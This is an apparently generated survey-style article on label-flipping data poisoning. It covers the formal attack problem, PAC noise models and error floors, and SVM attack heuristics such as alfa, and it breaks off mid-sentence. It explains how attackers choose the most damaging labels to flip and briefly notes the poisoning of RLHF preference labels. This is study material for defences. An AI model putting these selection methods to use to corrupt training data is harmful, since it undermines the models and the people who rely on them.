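# Label-flipping attacks: from support vector machines to deep networks and federated averaging

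## What label flipping is and the models it attacks

A label-flipping attack changes some of the labels in a machine-learning classifier's training data and leaves the inputs as they were. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, and usually learns from examples that people have already labelled. If an attacker relabels some of the spam in those examples as legitimate, the classifier learns from false labels as well as true ones and may then misclassify new mail. Label flipping is a type of data poisoning attack, which tampers with the data a model learns from. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues call label flipping the most straightforward way to poison a model. An early study, *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), was written with spam filters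 and intrusion detectors in mind.

### The formal problem

Suppose the training set holds $n$ examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, each an input with a label, and that there are two classes, $-1$ and $+1$. The attacker replaces the list of labels $y$ with a new list $z$ and touches nothing else. A flip budget $r$ caps the number of places where the two lists may differ:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}[z_i\neq y_i]\le r,$$

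where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes the constraint is the same, and the attacker also chooses which wrong class each flipped example gets. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, state the attacker's problem as a search for the allowed $z$ that maximises $R(f_z)$. Here $f_z$ is the classifier that training produces from the labels $z$, and $R$ is its error on data with honest labels.

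The attacker can score a candidate labelling $z$ exactly only by training a model on it. With 100 examples and a budget of 10 flips, there are about 19 trillion candidates, so practical attacks rely on shortcuts.

Label flipping differs from ordinary label error in how the wrong labels are chosen. An annotator who mislabels 10 examples in 100 produces one of those 19 trillion labellings more or less by accident, and it is probably fairly harmless. An attacker searches for the most harmful one. A learner that copes well with 10% random error may therefore still do badly against 10% chosen flips.

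### What label flipping leaves alone

Many poisoning attacks work through the inputs. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues explain in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that the attacker sends spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the filter then starts to mistake legitimate mail for spam. The label on such a message is arguably correct, and the damage comes from the text. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also injected specially crafted training points.

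*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers changes to both inputs and labels in one scheme, with a bound $\epsilon$ on how far an example's features may move and a bound $\nu$ on changes to labels. Label flipping is the case $\epsilon=0$. Setting $\nu=0$ instead gives a clean-label attack, in which the attacker perturbs inputs but cannot control the labels. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives malware detection as a natural setting for clean-label attacks, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing platform but antivirus signatures determine its label.

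An attack can flip labels and still fall outside the definition above. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tests a variant in which the attacker takes examples from the test set, flips their labels and adds them to the training set. This variant invents no inputs, but it enlarges the dataset, which the definition excludes.

A backdoor attack often includes false labels too. The attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and relabels those images as a class of the attacker's choosing. After training, the model assigns that class to any image that carries the trigger. The attacker therefore has to alter inputs both during training and when the model is in use, whereas a label-flipping attack causes errors on unmodified test inputs.

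### Goals, knowledge and routes

An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the error on all test inputs until the classifier is useless. A targeted attack aims for errors on one class or on chosen inputs. Leaving other predictions alone helps the attacker, because a model whose overall accuracy barely changes attracts less attention. Label flipping can serve either goal. According to NIST, an indiscriminate label-flipping attack may require a large percentage of poisoned samples, whereas an attacker who controls labels can change the prediction on a few chosen inputs with just several examples that carry the label the attacker wants.

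Anybody with access to a label can flip it, but finding the $r$ most damaging flips takes knowledge of the other examples and of the learner. NIST is describing the first step when it calls label flipping a simple black-box strategy, meaning that the attacker knows next to nothing about the system. Xiao and colleagues are describing the second, and they assume a white-box attacker with perfect knowledge of the system and its training data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) puts an early label-flip attack in an intermediate category, for attackers who see the training data but neither the model nor the test data.

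The all-knowing attacker is unrealistic but useful for testing defences, because a defence that holds against it also holds against every less informed attacker with the same budget. Xiao and colleagues also assume that every label is equally easy to flip, which is more questionable because a real attacker can usually change some labels easily and others not at all.

In their own examples of how an attacker might reach the labels, the attacker controls only a small part of the dataset. Collaborative spam filters learn from user feedback, so someone with an ordinary account can mislabel their own messages. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, asks users to check its decisions. Researchers who build detectors for "crowdturfing" sites, which pay people to run spam campaigns, collect training data from those same sites, whose administrators can pollute it.

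Documented attacks are harder to find. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world but lists a few incidents, including several large-scale efforts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Bursztein, who worked on anti-abuse at Google, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that groups of spammers tried to skew the filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam, which supplied false labels through user feedback. Cinà and colleagues mention another case, in which extremists tagged pictures of wheeled portable ovens as "Jewish baby strollers" to poison Google's image search. The group may well have supplied the pictures too, which would take the case outside the strict definition of label flipping.

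### Support vector machines

The first detailed attacks had the support vector machine (SVM) as their victim. An SVM is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can, at a price for each violation. In its linear form it computes a score

$$f(x)=w^\top x+b$$

and predicts $+1$ if the score is at least zero and $-1$ otherwise. The boundary is where $f(x)=0$. On either side of it, the places where $f(x)=1$ and $f(x)=-1$ form the edges of an empty strip, or nearly empty if the classes overlap. This strip is the margin. Its width is $2/\|w\|$, so a smaller $w$ means a wider margin.

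The price of a violation is the hinge loss,

$$\ell(f(x),y)=\max(0,\,1-y f(x)).$$

The hinge loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. It rises linearly once the example crosses the edge of the margin, reaching 1 at the boundary and continuing to increase beyond it. Flipping a label changes the sign of $y$, so an example with $yf(x)=3$ goes from a loss of 0 to a loss of 4 if the classifier doesn't change. Training can then reduce this loss by moving the classifier.

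Training solves what textbooks call the primal problem:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)).$$

The first term favours a wide margin and the second favours few violations. The setting $C$ controls the trade-off between them. A small $C$ gives stronger regularisation, which keeps the margin wide even if some training examples end up on the wrong side.

The same solution comes out of a second problem, the dual, which has one variable $\alpha_i$ for each training example:

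$$\min_{0\le\alpha_i\le C}\ \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j\,y_i y_j\,k(x_i,x_j)-\sum_i\alpha_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i y_i\alpha_i=0.$$

The score is then $f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,k(x_i,x)+b$, where the function $k$ is called the kernel. In the linear case, $k(x,z)$ is the inner product $x^\top z$. Other kernels measure similarity differently and let the SVM draw curved boundaries, because they equal inner products in a richer space. The SVM never has to compute coordinates in that space.

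Examples well outside the margin on their own side get $\alpha_i=0$, and deleting them would not change the boundary. The examples with $\alpha_i>0$ are the support vectors, which determine the boundary. Those that violate the margin have the maximum value, $\alpha_i=C$.

In the dual, flipping labels changes only the signs $y_i$. The inputs stay fixed, so every kernel value $k(x_i,x_j)$ does too. The cap keeps the weight of each example, flipped or not, from exceeding $C$. Both problems are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. Anyone who has the data can therefore compute exactly how a given set of flips changes the classifier.

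### One flip on a line

Take five training examples on a line: two at $x=-2$ with label $-1$, and one at $x=1$ and two at $x=2$ with label $+1$. For any $C$ of at least $2/9$, the SVM puts its boundary at $-0.5$, halfway between the closest members of the two classes. The example at $x=1$ is a support vector with $\alpha=2/9$. Now an attacker flips its label to $-1$. Solving the primal problem again gives:

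| $C$ | $w$ | $b$ | New boundary | Hinge loss on the flipped example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 or more | 2 | −3 | 1.5 | 0 |

With $C=0.5$, the boundary moves by half a unit to where it would be without the example at $x=1$, and the flipped example counts as a violation. With $C=2$, the penalty for violations is large enough that the best solution fits the false label perfectly. The margin is a quarter as wide as at $C=0.5$, and every test input between $-0.5$ and $1.5$ changes class. The flip raises the example's weight from $2/9$ to 2.

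One flip in five is a very large budget, and the choice of which label to flip also matters. The example at $x=1$ was the positive example closest to the other class, and there was no other example at the same point to offset the flipped label.

### Deep networks and federated averaging

A deep network passes an input through many layers of simple units with adjustable parameters, and its last layer gives a probability for each class. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, so if the label is flipped, the loss falls as the network gives the wrong class a higher probability. Stochastic gradient descent reduces this loss in steps. Each step computes the gradient of the average loss over a batch of examples and shifts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. The loss is not convex in the parameters,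 and the final parameters depend on the random start and the order of the batches as well as on the labels. To remove one of these complications, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes that the attack leaves the batch order unchanged.

All of this still supposes centralised training, where a single party holds the dataset and can inspect it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated averaging (FedAvg) for data that should stay where it is, such as photos and typed text on phones. Each device is a client. Training runs in rounds:

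1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current parameters $\theta_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $\theta_t$ and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, for a set number of epochs and with a set batch size.
3. The client sends back its new parameters $\theta_{t+1}^k$ and keeps its data.
4. The server takes the average, weighted by the size of each client's dataset, and the next round begins from there:

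$$\theta_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{\sum_{j\in S_t}n_j}\,\theta_{t+1}^k.$$

If every client takes part and makes one gradient step on its full dataset, federated averaging is identical to gradient descent on the pooled data. A flipped label on somebody's phone then has the same effect as one in a data centre. With more local steps the two methods are no longer identical, and for a non-convex loss the average of several good models could in principle be arbitrarily bad. McMahan and colleagues got a bad average from two digit-recognition networks, each trained on 600 images from a different random start. When the two networks shared a start, as clients in a FedAvg round do, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. However, they observed this in one small network, with both 600-image samples drawn from the same distribution. Real clients tend to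 have heterogeneous data, so one client's dataset may not be representative of the whole.

In federated learning, the attacker controls some of the clients. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, consider an adversary who adds devices to the federation, compromises existing ones or bribes their owners. Each malicious client relabels all its examples of one class as another, say airplanes as birds, and otherwise follows the protocol. A client could also send the server doctored parameters, but that is model poisoning, a stronger attack. The attacker's budget is now most naturally counted in clients, though it can be converted to flipped labels. In the paper's default set-up, 50 clients share 50,000 images in ten classes evenly and 5 clients are malicious, which comes to roughly 500 flips, or 1% of all labels. The attacker cannot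 pick the 500 most damaging labels in the federation, because it can flip only the airplanes its 5 clients have and never sees the other clients' data.

In federated learning, the defender has no list of labels to check. Goldblum and colleagues point out that the updates may be hidden too, because secure aggregation, which protects users' privacy cryptographically, masks each one before it reaches the server.

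Most of the exact results on label flipping rely on pooled data, a convex training problem or both, and FedAvg on a deep network has neither. The attacks on SVMs search over one list of labels and exploit convexity. The certificates, which are proofs that a prediction stays the same under any $r$ flips, assume a defender who can relabel, divide or retrain on the entire dataset. There are some connections between the two settings, such as the one-step case above and the neural tangent kernel, which relates very wide networks to kernel methods like the SVM. How much of the centralised theory applies to FedAvg on deep networks is an open question, and the answer probably depends on which of the two assumptions each result needs.

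## Learning theory of wrong labels before the attacks

Theorists began to study wrong labels in the mid-1980s, about 25 years before the first attacks on SVMs. They mostly asked what any learning algorithm could achieve, whether or not its training problem was convex. They worked in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In this model, an unknown distribution generates the inputs, and an unknown target function from a known class labels them. The learner sees a sample and must, with high probability, find a hypothesis with error below some $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution. The error is the probability that the hypothesis disagrees with the target on a fresh input.

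Noise models describe how the sample may be corrupted. In each model, $\eta$ is the noise rate, and an attacker who flips $r$ of $n$ labels produces a noise rate of $\eta=r/n$.

- **Random classification noise**, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed in 1988, flips each label independently with probability $\eta<1/2$.
- **Malicious noise** gives an adversary each example with probability $\eta$. The adversary may replace both its input and its label with anything. Valiant proposed this model in 1985, and Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out its limits.
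- **Nasty noise** comes from Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*. The adversary sees the whole sample first and then picks which examples to replace. Their number follows a binomial distribution with mean $\eta n$.

A label-flipping attacker chooses which examples to corrupt, as the nasty adversary does, but can change only their labels. This restricted model is called nasty classification noise.

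### Random flips average out

Suppose a hypothesis is wrong on a share $R$ of inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label if it is wrong and the label is honest, or if it is right and the label is flipped. The total rate of disagreement is

$$(1-\eta)R+\eta(1-R)=\eta+(1-2\eta)R.$$

For any $\eta$ below one half, this disagreement rate rises with $R$, so the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements is still the best one. However, the learner needs more data because noise shrinks the differences between hypotheses. At $\eta=0.4$ they are a fifth of their noise-free size, and detecting them takes roughly 25 times as many examples.

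Finding the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels can be computationally infeasible. But Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under random noise, as long as the noise rate stays a fixed distance below one half.

### The two error floors

An adversary can do something that chance cannot, which is to concentrate the errors. Take two possible targets that agree everywhere except at one input $x^*$, and let $x^*$ carry probability $p$. Under malicious noise, an honest copy of $x^*$ with its true label turns up with probability $(1-\eta)p$. Every time the adversary gets an example, it substitutes $x^*$ with the wrong label, which happens with probability $\eta$. If

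$$(1-\eta)p=\eta,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

the learner sees $x^*$ equally often with each label, and the sample looks the same under both targets. Whatever it predicts at $x^*$ is wrong for one of them, and the error is then at least $\eta/(1-\eta)$. With 5% noise, that is about 5.3%.

Kearns and Li use four inputs and separate distributions for the two classes, but the balancing step is the same. They state the result as a limit on $\eta$, which must be below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$. More data or computing time doesn't relax this limit.

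The nasty adversary can do more damage than the malicious one without inventing any inputs. Suppose $x^*$ has probability 10% and $\eta$ is 5%. The adversary flips the label of each occurrence of $x^*$ with probability 1/2, so each example has a 5% chance of being flipped, which the model allows. The learner again sees an even split and may be wrong on all 10%. In general, the adversary can do this to a point with probability $p=2\eta$, so the error floor is $2\eta$. This is about twice the malicious floor because each flip removes a true label from $x^*$ as well as adding a false one.

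Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below $2\eta$ for any non-trivial class, but that a learner can get arbitrarily close to $2\eta$. For label flips, the second result has a short proof. The target disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the labels in the corrupted sample, so the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements disagrees with at most that fraction. The two can therefore differ on at most $2\eta$ of the training inputs. For this bound to carry over to new inputs, the class needs a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way), and the sample must be large compared with that dimension. Deep networks, which can fit even random labels, rarely meet the second condition.

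Suppose instead that chance decides which labels the attacker can flip, roughly as when someone controls a random 5% of the accounts in a collaborative spam filter. On average, no input then has more than 5% of its labels wrong, so the majority label is right everywhere. This is called Massart noise, in which the flip rate may vary from input to input but stays below a fixed limit under one half. The $2\eta$ floor disappears for a learner with enough data and computing time, because that floor depends on the attacker's freedom to choose which examples to mislabel.

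Xiao and colleagues quote both floors in their paper on attacking SVMs. They correctly attribute $2\eta$ to adversarial label noise, but they attribute $\eta/(1-\eta)$ to stochastic label noise. For the latter they cite Kearns and Li, whose bound is for malicious noise. Kearns and Li contrast it with random classification noise, for which Angluin and Laird had shown that some classes are learnable at any rate below one half. The expression also appears in Kearns and Li's paper for random noise, in a theorem about learners that see examples of only one class and know only an upper limit on the noise rate. That theorem doesn't cover SVMs, which train on both classes.

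Both floors assume that the classifier gives a fixed answer for each input. A classifier that tosses a coin at $x^*$ is wrong only half the time there, whichever target is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out the best possible error for such randomised classifiers:

| Noise model | What the adversary can do | Floor, fixed answers | Floor, randomised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
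| Random classification | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | Replace a random share $\eta$ of examples | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
| Nasty | Replace any share $\eta$ of examples | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ |
| Nasty classification | Flip any share $\eta$ of labels | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |

Blanc also shows that the higher error floors apply only when some input keeps recurring. When no single input has much probability, as with photographs, a deterministic classifier can come close to the lower ones.

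### Why the SVM does worse

The learner that meets the $2\eta$ floor minimises the number of disagreements, also called the 0–1 loss. An SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, because that makes training convex. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) calls a loss noise-tolerant if minimising it on noisy labels gives a classifier as accurate on honest data as minimising it on honest labels does. Under uniform noise, where every label has the same probability of being flipped, the 0–1 loss is noise-tolerant and the hinge loss is not.

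To see why, write $m=yf(x)$ for the score times the honest label. The expected loss once labels flip with probability $\eta$ is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(m)+\eta\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell(m)+\eta\,[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)].$$

For the 0–1 loss the bracket always equals 1, so the noise doesn't change which classifier is best. For the hinge loss the bracket is 2 inside the margin and $1+|m|$ outside it, so random flips penalize large scores, even correct ones.

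Manwani and Sastry have a counterexample with three equally likely inputs on a line: 5 and 10 with label $-1$, and 11 with label $+1$. Each label flips with probability 0.3. Leaving out the SVM's margin term, which is reasonable for very large $C$, the total hinge losses are:

| Classifier | Boundary | Loss on honest labels | Expected loss on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=2x-21$ | 10.5 | 0 | 4.8 |
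| $f(x)=(x-8)/3$ | 8 | 1.67 | 2.47 |

The first classifier is perfect on clean labels. But it gives the input 5 a score of $-11$, so a flipped label there produces a loss of 12, and flips at 5 account for 3.6 of its expected loss of 4.8. The second classifier minimises the expected loss under noise, but it misclassifies the input 10. Every classifier that labels all three inputs correctly has an expected loss above 2.52. More data would not fix this, because these losses are already expected values.

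Squared error, which is also convex, does better here. Manwani and Sastry show that for linear classifiers, uniform noise multiplies the whole solution by $1-2\eta$, so the boundary does not move. In this example it stays at about 10.14 with or without noise, and the classifier labels all three inputs correctly. This tolerance fails once the flip probability depends on the input, which an attacker who chooses labels can easily arrange.

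Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2020), in *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, conclude from the hinge-loss result that SVMs are not robust to uniform label noise. That is true as a general statement, but the result is a counterexample and doesn't show that random flips hurt on every dataset. According to *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019), some convex losses tolerate random noise when a wide margin separates the classes. The same paper proves that under Massart noise, minimising a convex loss can fail to give even a slightly useful classifier, despite a wide margin.

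One solution is a loss that levels off for badly misclassified examples. The sigmoid and ramp losses do this, and *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) proves that they tolerate uniform noise. They also tolerate non-uniform noise if the classes are perfectly separable under the correct labels and a parameter of the loss is large enough. Neither loss is convex, though. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues had kept the problem convex and instead corrected the SVM's kernel matrix for random flips.

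### Halfspaces and efficient algorithms

A linear SVM learns a halfspace, a rule that labels each input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. Much of the later theory is about how well an algorithm with a feasible running time can learn a halfspace from adversarially flipped labels. The benchmark is $\mathrm{opt}$, the lowest error rate that any halfspace achieves on the corrupted labels. If a halfspace fits the honest labels perfectly and the attacker flips a share $\eta$ of them, $\mathrm{opt}$ is at most $\eta$. These results concern the error on the corrupted labels, which can differ from the error on the honest labels by up to $\eta$.

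Without assumptions about the inputs, doing even slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable in the worst case. Positive results therefore assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian or similarly regular distribution. For log-concave distributions, which include the Gaussian, known algorithms can get within $\varepsilon$ of $\mathrm{opt}$, but their running time grows very fast as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) notes that strong computational barriers remain in several such problems even with Gaussian inputs.

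An error of a constant times $\mathrm{opt}$ is easier to reach. Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, reach it with stochastic gradient descent on a smoothed 0–1 loss, using on the order of $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. The boundary must pass through the origin. The inputs must be centred with equal variance in every direction, and in any two-dimensional projection their density must be bounded, must not vanish near the centre and must fall off far away. If the loss is smoothed too little, the gradient depends mostly on inputs near the current boundary, and the attacker may have flipped the labels of all of those.

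They also prove that convex losses cannot match this. For Gaussian inputs, they construct a single pattern of flips, on points far from the origin, for which every non-decreasing convex loss leads to an error at least of order $\mathrm{opt}\sqrt{\log(1/\mathrm{opt})}$. Leaving out the constant, that is about 1.5 times $\mathrm{opt}$ when $\mathrm{opt}$ is 10%, and 2.6 times when it is 0.1%. The error is larger with heavier tails. In one heavy-tailed family it is of order $\mathrm{opt}^{2/3}$, or 1% when 0.1% of labels are wrong, again up to a constant.

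A margin gives only partial protection. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least $\gamma$ from the true boundary. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) cites a result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that minimising a convex loss can then guarantee error $\varepsilon$ only if the corruption rate is at most of order $\varepsilon\gamma$. For a margin of 0.1 and a target error of 5%, that is roughly 0.5%. Another of their algorithms tolerates a rate higher by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$.

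Limits on computing time also change how much the adversary gains by choosing which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues show that if an efficient algorithm must work for every input distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise at the same rate. If the algorithm only has to work for one fixed distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large, under a standard cryptographic assumption. They construct classes that an efficient algorithm learns well under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on them under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. These classes are artificial, though, and the nasty adversary may alter inputs as well as labels.

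### Distributions, datasets and single predictions

All these theorems concern distributions and average error. The $2\eta$ floor means that some distribution exists on which an attacker can force that much error. The attack in its proof works only if a single input makes up $2\eta$ of the data, so it doesn't help an attacker with 500 distinct emails and a budget of 25 flips choose which labels to flip, or estimate how much the flips would raise the error of a particular SVM. The damage might be far below $2\eta = 10\%$, because the emails don't match the worst case, or far above it, because an SVM isn't the best possible learner.

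The guarantees are just as hard for the defender to use. A learner with error at most 10% may still be wrong about any given message, and the theorem doesn't identify which messages it classifies correctly. The constants can also be enormous. With the constants in the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues, the bound for Gaussian inputs is non-trivial only if fewer than one label in ten million is wrong. Such constants are usually loose, and the algorithm probably does much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that for any real dataset.

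## Attacks on support vector machines, 2011 to 2017

An attacker who can flip only a fixed number of labels needs to know which ones to flip in a given dataset. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) addresses this problem for SVMs. It proposes a defence against random flips, called the kernel correction, and a heuristic for choosing adversarial flips. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues describe the heuristic step by step in their follow-up paper, which first appeared in 2015.

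### The first heuristic

The heuristic favours examples that the clean SVM classifies correctly and with confidence. Such an example has weight $\alpha_i=0$, which can rise to $C$ once the attacker flips its label. A misclassified example is a poor choice, because flipping its label would make it agree with the classifier.

Flips chosen by confidence alone can cancel each other out. If the attacker flips positive and negative examples all along the boundary, the two groups push it in opposite directions. The heuristic therefore draws a random hyperplane (a flat boundary like the SVM's own) and prioritizes flipping positive examples on one side of it and negative examples on the other, which tends to rotate the SVM's boundary.

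Each example gets the value

$$v_i=\frac{\alpha_i}{C}-\beta_1 s_i-\beta_2 t_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is $y_if(x_i)$ divided by its largest value in the training set, and $t_i$ is the same quantity for the random hyperplane. The attacker flips the $r$ labels with the smallest $v_i$, retrains the SVM and measures its test error. The attacker repeats this with many random hyperplanes and keeps the set of flips that gives the highest test error. With the suggested setting $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.1$, the first term usually dominates, so examples with zero weight come first, and the other two terms mostly determine the order among them.

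### A two-level problem

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, wrote the attack down as an optimisation problem. If $T$ is a test set with honest labels and $c_i$ is the cost of flipping label $i$, the attacker solves

$$\max_z\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell(f_z(x),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^n c_i\,\mathbb{I}[z_i\neq y_i]\le r,$$

where $f_z$ is again the SVM trained on the labels $z$. Training is itself a minimisation problem, so one optimisation problem sits inside another. Problems with this nested structure are called bilevel. The attacker controls $z$ and wants a high loss on honest labels, while the SVM responds to each $z$ by minimising the loss on the labels it sees. Because every flip can change the classifier, and with it the effect of all the other flips, the attacker can't simply add up the damage from individual flips.

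Both papers call the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time and that most computer scientists expect none to exist. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert argue that even the simplest bilevel problems, with linear functions at both levels, are NP-hard. This suggests that their own problem is hard but doesn't prove it, because a special case of a hard problem can be easy. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give no proof.

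For one kind of SVM, a proof is short. Take a linear SVM without the offset $b$, and make $C$ so small that every example has weight $C$ whatever its label. Then $w=C\sum_i z_ix_i$. Let the training inputs be $(a_1,0),\dots,(a_n,0)$ for some positive integers $a_i$, plus one more input $(0,\tfrac12)$ whose label is $z_0$. There are two test inputs, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the honest label of both is $-1$. Writing $S=\sum_i z_ia_i$, their scores are

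$$C\left(S+\tfrac{z_0}{2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad C\left(-S+\tfrac{z_0}{2}\right).$$

The SVM misclassifies both test inputs only if neither score is negative. Since $S$ is an integer, that requires $S=0$ and $z_0=+1$. An attacker with an unlimited budget can therefore cause both errors exactly when the integers $a_i$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-hard. However, partition is difficult only when the integers are very large, so the proof doesn't show that the attack is hard on ordinary datasets.

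With a single test input, the same SVM is easy to attack optimally because each flip changes the score by a fixed amount. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) proves that flipping the most influential labels first gives the minimum number of flips. For harder cases, *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) rewrites the bilevel problem as an equivalent mixed-integer linear programme, which standard solvers can handle. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* includes provably optimal flips for a linear SVM on a small two-dimensional dataset. Outside SVMs, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether flipping human preference labels can steer training to a chosen target model, according to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

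Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried a brute-force search for the best 20 flips among 300 labels. The search required checking more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations, and they stopped it after a month on a 12-core workstation.

### alfa

Their practical alternative, alfa (adversarial label flip attack), replaces the attacker's objective with an easier one. The attacker looks for labels that the original classifier fits badly and that a new classifier can fit well. Training on such labels should produce a classifier that disagrees with the original one. Both conditions lower the same expression, the new classifier's loss minus the old one's, so the two levels merge into one minimisation.

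For each example, let $\xi_i^0$ be the original classifier's hinge loss on the honest label and $\xi_i^1$ its loss on the flipped label. Let $\varepsilon_i^0$ and $\varepsilon_i^1$ be the same losses for the new classifier. An indicator $q_i$ is 1 if the attacker flips label $i$ and 0 otherwise. With equal costs, alfa minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-q_i)(\varepsilon_i^0-\xi_i^0)+q_i(\varepsilon_i^1-\xi_i^1)\Big]$$

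over $q$, $w$ and $b$, subject to $\sum_iq_i\le r$. Because whole-number variables make such problems hard, alfa lets each $q_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train the SVM on the honest labels, and compute $\xi_i^0$ and $\xi_i^1$ for every example.
2. Set all the new losses $\varepsilon_i^0$ and $\varepsilon_i^1$ to zero.
3. Hold the new losses fixed and choose the best $q$. The objective is linear in $q$, so this is a linear programme.
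4. Hold $q$ fixed and find the best $w$ and $b$. This is a quadratic programme, in effect SVM training with each input present twice. The copy with the honest label has the penalty $C(1-q_i)$ and the copy with the flipped label has $Cq_i$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they converge, and flip the $r$ labels with the largest $q_i$.

In the first linear programme the new losses are all zero, so flipping label $i$ lowers the objective by $C$ times the score $\xi_i^1-\xi_i^0$. Take three examples whose correctly signed margins $yf(x)$ are 2, 0.5 and $-1$:

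| $yf(x)$ | Loss on honest label | Loss on flipped label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

With a budget of one flip, alfa picks the example with margin 2, which the SVM had classified correctly and with the most confidence. It would never pick the third example in the first round, because the original classifier already predicts the flipped label. The score always rises with the margin, so the first round flips the correctly classified examples furthest from the boundary.

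Later rounds take into account how the classifier has reacted. Write $m_i$ for an example's margin under the original classifier, $m_i'$ for its margin under the new one (both measured against the honest label), and

$$h(m)=\max(0,1+m)-\max(0,1-m).$$

The score is then $h(m_i)-h(m_i')$. It is largest for examples that the original classifier got right by a wide margin and the new one gets wrong by a wide margin. Suppose retraining after the first flip changes the three margins to $-1$, $-4$ and $-1$. The scores become 5, 6 and 0, and alfa flips the second example instead of the first.

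When all flips have the same cost, the linear programme always has a solution with every $q_i$ equal to 0 or 1, so relaxing $q$ does not worsen the result of that step. Step 4 is ordinary SVM training on the current labels. Alternating between the two steps never makes the objective worse, but it can settle on a set of flips that neither step improves even though a better set exists. A flipped example also tends to stay flipped, because training on its false label lowers $m_i'$ and raises the example's score. In the 2012 experiments, alfa typically converged in 5 to 10 rounds, which took about 3 seconds for 300 examples.

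### Gradients, tilting and clusters

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues added three attacks. The first, alfa-cr, lets each label $z_i$ be a real number, computes how the SVM's loss on the original labels changes with $z_i$, and uses gradient ascent to increase that loss.

The gradient has to pass through the SVM's training, and the optimality conditions of the dual problem make this possible. At the solution,

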